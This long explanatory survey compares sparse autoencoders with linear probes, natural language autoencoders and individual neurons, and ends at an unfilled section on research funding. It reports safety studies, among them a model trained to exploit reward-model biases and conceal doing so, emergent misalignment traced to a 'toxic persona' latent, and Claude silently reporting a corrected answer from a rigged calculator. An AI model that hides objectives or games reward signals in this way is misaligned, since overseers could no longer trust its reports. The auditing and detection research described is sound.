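An SAE's usefulness is a separate question from whether it finds a model's real features. An SAE could recover those features perfectly and still add nothing to a task such as detecting harmful requests, if a simpler method works equally well. It could also be useful without finding real features, since a latent that blends several related ones might still be a good detector.

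When labelled examples exist, the usual alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, which is trained on the original activations. A classifier trained on SAE latents has only the information the SAE kept, but it may overfit less. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any set of up to 3,585 examples, even if their labels are random. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit errors and coincidences in the training data, so it might do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test cases differ from the training examples.

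### Probing on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activation at the last token. The standard methods, which included logistic regression, used these raw activations. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

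They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For each task, they chose the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. The change in test AUC measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available.

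With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the labels.
- On eight tasks, they tested the probes on a different kind of data, such as prompts in another language.

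SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the first three difficulties. On the shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

Irrelevant latents explain part of that last result. For three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", for example, o1 ranked a latent for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight.

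### How the early gains disappeared

In a forum post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels describe three promising results for SAEs that faded when they improved the comparison.

When Kantamneni and Engels picked the best method by its test score, SAE probes appeared to win on some datasets with very noisy labels. Picking this way favours whichever side has more entries. If ten probes are all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance moves each test score independently by about 0.02, the best of the ten will typically look about 0.03 better than it is. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better method.

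Taking each latent's highest activation across all tokens in the prompt also helped, raising the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. Against a baseline that also combined information from all the tokens, the share dropped to 8.7%.

The third result was that SAE latents could reveal faults in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. Others showed that, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI text ended with a full stop more often. An ordinary probe revealed the same problems when the team ran it over general text and looked at which tokens it scored highest. The team had previously thought that only SAEs could do this.

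The SAE method was still considerably easier, partly because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents, though Kantamneni and Engels had hoped to find a larger advantage. They also doubt that the probe method would work when the misleading pattern is only the second or third most important one.

### Detecting disguised harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study of one practical task, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes had not seen.

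A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which uses all the latents at once, had a lower AUC than a probe trained on the original activation. The difference was only 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the reconstruction probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the ordinary probe. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar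 prompts.

SAEs did help the project find flaws in its data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated them from the harmful prompts fired on question marks. The researchers removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. They think they might have found the giveaways without SAEs, but aren't sure.

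### AxBench and a rematch

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them, and SAEs were not competitive on either task. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote the training data, which included responses to the same kind of instruction with and without a given concept. For detection, the best methods included using the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

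The low steering scores partly reflect poor choices of latents, since Arad and colleagues raised the scores by discarding latents with little direct effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) raised them further, close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. They also found that good steering may not require very sparse SAEs.

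However, Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select and describe the latents. Their result shows that dictionaries contain better steering directions than the original test suggested, but someone with labelled data could also use it to fine-tune the model or calculate a direction. LoRA itself did worse than prompting in the original comparison.

### Do failed probes count against SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that probing experiments like DeepMind's test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few understandable concepts, and don't really test SAEs. He argued that this hypothesis could be false, so even a perfect SAE might not yield probes that generalise better.

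The question-mark latent supports Marks's argument, because it represented something real and was easy to understand but was an unreliable sign of harm. A perfect dictionary would contain latents for every misleading pattern in the data as well as for the useful ones, and picking the latents that best separate the training examples would not distinguish the misleading latents from the useful ones. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use.

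His objection doesn't apply to the probe that DeepMind trained on reconstructions, because that probe wasn't limited to a few concepts. A perfect SAE's reconstructions would have lost no information, so the probe's result counts against these particular SAEs, even if the failure of the sparse probes doesn't.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap is bad for SAEs whether harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or the SAE failed to find it. He added that his view also rested on several failed applications and on problems such as absorption. Nanda and Marks disagree more about what SAEs are for than about the data. Marks had never expected SAEs to provide a complete list of the model's concepts, and was content to treat them as a sophisticated way of grouping activations.

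### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues (2025) make a more general defence in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Supervised methods have the advantage in probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, and the aim of discovery is to find such concepts. For example, an auditor might want to know what is biasing a model's decisions, or a medical researcher what in a set of patient notes predicts an illness, without having a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern known concepts and that the recent successes mostly concern unknown ones.

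One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. In 2025, OpenAI researchers compared the activity of SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. The latent that had the most effect on this behaviour was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

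The researchers did not have to guess in advance that a persona was involved, and the steering results show that the direction affects the behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show that they needed an SAE to find it. The difference between average activations before and after fine-tuning also gives a direction, and one could try to interpret it from the texts that align with it most strongly, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probes. Methods for discovery should also be compared with baselines, although these are harder to choose than for classification.

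### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

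This shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful investigation, but the winning teams also had other tools. Marks, who led the work, later said that searching the training data by meaning had been a good baseline. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up with AI agents in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The researchers worry that the SAE may have served mostly as a complicated way to search the training data.

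Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared agents given different sets of tools, with and without an SAE. This time, they trained the SAE on general text only. An agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the agents could search the training data. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias, so the agents could find an odd habit but not the reason for it.

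### Predicting what a model will do

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) removed the tools in a different setting, where nobody had planted the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments, including some in which the edit made little difference.

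Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also look up descriptions of the 15 most active latents at chosen tokens. Neither these descriptions nor two other tools that translate activations into text improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings didn't help.

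The tools changed some predictions, but the improvements and mistakes cancelled out. Their output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The transcript often already contained the same hints.

The test excluded steering and ablation because an agent that can intervene could run something close to the experiment it is supposed to predict. The test therefore did not measure whether latents help when researchers can manipulate them. It showed that a strong language model reading the transcript is a hard baseline to beat, and much of the earlier work on SAEs did not include that comparison.

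### Natural language autoencoders

One of the other two tools was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of latents. It works as follows:

1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the studied model, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z.
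2. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only z and predicts the activation, ĥ.
3. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns directly from the correct activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

A verbaliser that starts this training without preparation writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to imagine what a language model would be attending to in a text. The reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in activations after this stage and 60–80% after the full training.

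An NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, and nobody has to work out what a latent means. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in Russian, and they found some.

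In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded at the auditing task 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But when agents could search only the part that contained the invented documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

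Two details make this weaker evidence about NLAs and SAEs in general. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents, while the SAE was trained only on that model's activations on general text. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Even the better agents failed at least 85% of the time.

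NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate about 500 tokens for every activation. This makes it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript. SAEs and linear probes need far less compute, so they could suit large-scale monitoring better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used SAE latents to check an NLA's explanation. They rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanation suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. A circuit diagram built from SAE latents supported this, with a latent for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

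### How much NLAs invent

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe things that aren't in the prompt. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Anthropic checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the input text, which supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about specific details (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 2026). Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

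In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model answer questions about the original text from the description alone, and choose the text's true continuation from ten options. They also counted the claims in the descriptions that the original text contradicted or didn't support.

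| Studied model | Questions about the text | Choosing the continuation | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions were therefore informative even though most of their claims failed the check. For example, a description that gives the wrong king but the right dynasty still provides a lot of information about the text. The last column may also overstate how much of the NLAs' output is made up, because a correct claim about something the model had inferred, such as the user's native language, would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

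Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training used deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The share of the normal NLA's claims that were true also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. Both NLAs kept quoting the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. The tests with planted features showed the same weakness in SAEs.

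Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in NLA descriptions by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also tested whether NLAs reveal information that a model encodes but can't output when asked, such as a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. Qwen3-8B usually answered such questions better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B. For a small model, an NLA or an SAE therefore has to beat the simpler method of asking a stronger model to read the same text. Auditors of the most capable models can't use this method because they have no stronger model to ask.

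## Whether individual neurons can be read without a sparse autoencoder

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both require researchers to train a second model before they can study the first. Researchers accepted this because a network's own neurons seemed impossible to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up on neurons too early. If he is right, a large part of a language model can be studied without training a second model.

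### The case for a learned dictionary

The usual argument for SAEs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most neurons are polysemantic.
2. The cause is superposition. Many ways of sharing neurons between features would work about equally well, so it is largely arbitrary which features end up together.
3. Looking at neurons one at a time therefore can't separate the features, and researchers need a learned dictionary.

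The best-known evidence for the first premise is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had an obvious meaning. In 2023, neurons in language models looked just as hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

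The main example for the second premise came from the same image model. In 2020, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They thought the network was storing "car" across neurons that mostly detected dogs, so that an even later layer could recover it.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on InceptionV1's early layers uncovered curve detectors that researchers had not found by examining individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features.

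### The early evidence reread

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, has withdrawn his interpretation of the car circuit, which was that the network stored "car" in the dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron should combine those neurons' outputs and respond to cars. He reports that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This would make the pairing less arbitrary, but you still couldn't tell from this neuron alone whether a picture contains a cat.

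Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining. He added ordinary architectural improvements to Inception v1 while keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. This suggests that the old architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original's neurons. It doesn't rule out superposition, because superposition should occur when a network runs short of room, and he says the original's late layers did. He therefore also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated concepts.

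The missing curve detectors are harder for him to explain. They were in the early layers, and his diagnosis concerns the late ones.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call these inputs unrelated.

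### Poles and main jobs

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are dot products of the input with two separate lists of weights. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 4, the activation is about 11.8 when u is 3 and about −11.8 when u is −3. If g is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size for either value of u.

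The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed direction and adds the result to the residual stream, so strongly positive and strongly negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Different inputs also produce the two signs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong positive activations track the sum of the two weight lists and strong negative ones track their difference, and these two directions are almost at right angles. Cammarata therefore counts each sign, or pole, separately.

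In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. They count a neuron with a different job at each pole as two successes, although an older study would probably have called it polysemantic.

Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", which the audit tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

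A more basic problem is that a determined rater can find a connection between almost any two things. Goodfire's later study describes a neuron that activates on Colorado and, rarely, on tornadoes. Raters might disagree about whether it has two functions or just one, detecting "-ado". To check for this problem, a researcher could mix the real neurons with fakes, each made by combining texts that activate two different neurons, and count how often the same rater, without knowing which are fake, finds a single function in a fake.

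### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measures

The two figures look like a fiftyfold improvement in three years, but they answer different questions.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole neuron | One sign of a neuron |
| Question | Does a written description predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token? | Do its firings have one main job? |
| Weak activations | Affect the score | Count only above a chosen threshold |
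| Tools | Language models of 2023 | Language models of 2026 |

A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the Titanic neuron arguably has one main function, but the description "the Titanic" would not predict that it fires before "boat". The models studied also differ, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from cleaner neurons. Researchers could find out by applying the 2026 audit to the older model and the 2023 score to Qwen3-32B.

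### How many neurons a model needs

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

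This evidence covers two of the seven questions, fit and causal role, and the neurons do well on both. If the original loss were 2.0 nats, a 2.9% rise would be about 0.06 nats. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs added 0.08–0.12 nats when they replaced the activations at a single layer, while Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer. However, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer, compared with 64 latents in those SAEs, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

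The rest of the network includes the shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 kept from all the chosen experts together. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

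They then applied that limit to 23 open models. In every family of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
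| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

SAEs with 64 active latents in each of 60 layers would use fewer than 4,000 active latents in total, though replacing every layer at once would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. 286,000 neurons are far too many for a person to read, even if each has a clear label.

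The router may also make the neurons look more specific than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

### How well descriptions predict neurons

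Tigges and colleagues classify neurons by their role in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive each firing and which later ones it affects, then group similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one far more important than the others. This is a weaker claim than saying that 90% did, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE latents, random text makes this an easy test. Near misses, such as text about other ships for the Titanic neuron, would make it harder. If a neuron fires strongly in 3% of ordinary passages, a model with the same accuracy would be right only about 37% of the time when it predicted that the neuron fired.

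Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and a second test measures how much of that damage the neuron's description can help undo. Tigges and colleagues used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage. This is better evidence than a correlation because the test gives more weight to activations that affect the output. In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions name real triggers, but a description that missed half of a neuron's triggers could also pass.

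The good results for individual neurons mostly concern strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues place above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski independently found the same limit when they tested how well a judge could tell one unit's example texts from another's. Neurons did about as well as features from a learned dictionary when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

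Ignoring weak activations is partly justified, because a TopK SAE also sets most of its scores to zero, and the pruning result suggests that a neuron's weak activations matter little on average. However, an average over ordinary text may hide the cases that safety researchers care about most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that the field set out to explain novel and unexpected behaviour, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal.

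### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Neurons have a clear advantage in reproducibility. They are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model will examine the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained on it may find different features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some of the agreement between dictionaries comes from individual neurons. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a neuron layer's output from its input. They searched 13 published transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. In Gemma 3 transcoders, these "neuron features" made up 6–37% of the dictionary in late layers, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58–83% of feature activations there. Early layers had almost none.

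They also compared transcoders trained from different seeds. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Transcoder size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur | Neuron features among all that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

Neuron features are far more likely than other features to recur across seeds, but in the largest transcoder, about half of the features that recurred did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only neuron features recur, which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

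The features that didn't match neurons also moved less from their random starting weights and were less faithful to what the layer computes. Many were still easy to interpret, so being easy to interpret is again only weak evidence that a feature matters to the model.

Neurons and transcoders each do better on one of the standard scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output much worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

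### Concepts spread over several neurons

Even if every neuron has a single function, a concept may need several neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, "Austin". They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

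Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were as compact and faithful as those built from SAE latents. On a standard grammar task, making a verb agree with its subject, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse partly because they used the layer's output, which sums the neurons' contributions. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

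These circuits may look more complete than they are. A commenter in the forum discussion of *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* notes that when a search can remove many components, it can find removals whose errors happen to cancel, so a very small circuit still gives the right answer. The commenter suspects that this affects recent work on neurons but hasn't checked.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the Gospel writer and in an unrelated one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, an observer who sees only that a neuron promotes "John" still can't tell which John is meant.

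Neurons do worst on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in its strongest example, while the best neuron did so for almost none. But on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoders in all eight comparisons.

In practical use, neurons give results similar to those from SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike an SAE, they require no additional training.

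### Responses to Goodfire

The essay spread quickly and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks with Goodfire. Several researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* gives three of their objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier.
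- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. By his estimate, researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written a year earlier, Potts (2025) defended the field at length and recommended judging it claim by claim. His description of the essay as a hunch was more accurate in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements, though they studied only one model.

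Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Labeling each neuron doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the work was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That last question is crucial because superposition is a claim about combinations. No outside group has checked the 90% figure yet, but inneratom-ai say they plan to.

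### What would remain for sparse autoencoders

Even if Goodfire's claim held for every neuron in a language model, SAEs would still have a role in the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads, where the individual numbers have no special meaning. Many of the best-known dictionaries, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, describe activations in the residual stream.

Even if every neuron represented a distinct feature, the residual stream would still contain superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense, which is more features than dimensions. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds its own direction to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. A single layer would therefore write 3.5 times as many features as the stream has dimensions.

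It might be possible to describe the residual stream in terms of the neurons that wrote to it, without training a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers makes this more plausible. But attention also writes to the stream, and its contributions would have to be described separately.

Within the neuron layers, learned dictionaries would probably still help with early layers, where few transcoder features match neurons, and with narrow concepts such as two-word phrases. This advantage may shrink in models with more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a neuron that matched the two-word phrase in 20.1% of cases.

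## How investment in the research is measured

When Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved away from SAE research in March 2025, they speculated that the interpretability field was "somewhat over invested" in the method. Nobody has published a figure for how much the field had invested in it, which would be needed to check this. People instead cite grants, venture capital, staff numbers, computing power, papers and laboratories' stated plans, none of which measures SAE research alone.

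### Why the category matters

Funders mostly give money to organisations, where some of the staff use SAEs some of the time. Suppose a funder gives $10 million to a lab with 20 researchers. Six work on interpretability, and two of them spend half their time on SAEs. The whole $10 million counts as AI safety funding, but allocating it by working time gives $3 million for interpretability, of which $0.5 million is for SAEs. Outsiders can usually see only the $10 million, because labs don't publish how their staff divide their time.

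The categories also have unclear edges:

| Category | What it adds to the one above | Where the edge is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | | Transcoders, which Smith and colleagues call an SAE-based technique |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Studies of neurons and circuits | Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations but not the steps of a computation |
| All interpretability | Linear probes, steering with labelled examples | Reading a model's written reasoning |
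| AI safety | Evaluations, control, governance | Security and reliability work that companies would do anyway |

Even team names are an unreliable guide to how much is invested in the research. In December 2025, DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described its new programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and said the proposed work was broader than mechanistic interpretability. A total based on team names would still count all of that work as mechanistic interpretability.

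### Grants

The best source of information on a grant is the funder's own database, which typically gives the recipient, the amount, the date and a line or two about the purpose. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and was for years the largest private funder of AI safety, publishes one. The amounts are reliable, but the stated purpose is often too general to show which research method the grant funded.

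For example, Open Philanthropy gave the non-profit Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022 for general support. In 2022, researchers at Redwood worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, which later became a standard test for SAEs. Redwood was also working on other safety problems at the time, so a total for interpretability could include all $20.1 million, none of it, or a guess at the right share. Third-party totals depend on many such choices, and some also contain errors.

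Adding announced programmes to grants already paid would mix planned and actual spending, and could count the same money twice once the grants appear in a database. For example, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research, and Canada's government has budgeted C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. Both amounts also cover far more than interpretability.

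Corporate spending is probably the largest gap in measures of investment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the best-known SAEs with their own money, and none of them publishes what it spends on interpretability research. A total based on grants could therefore be tiny even if the method were receiving a great deal of money.

### Venture capital

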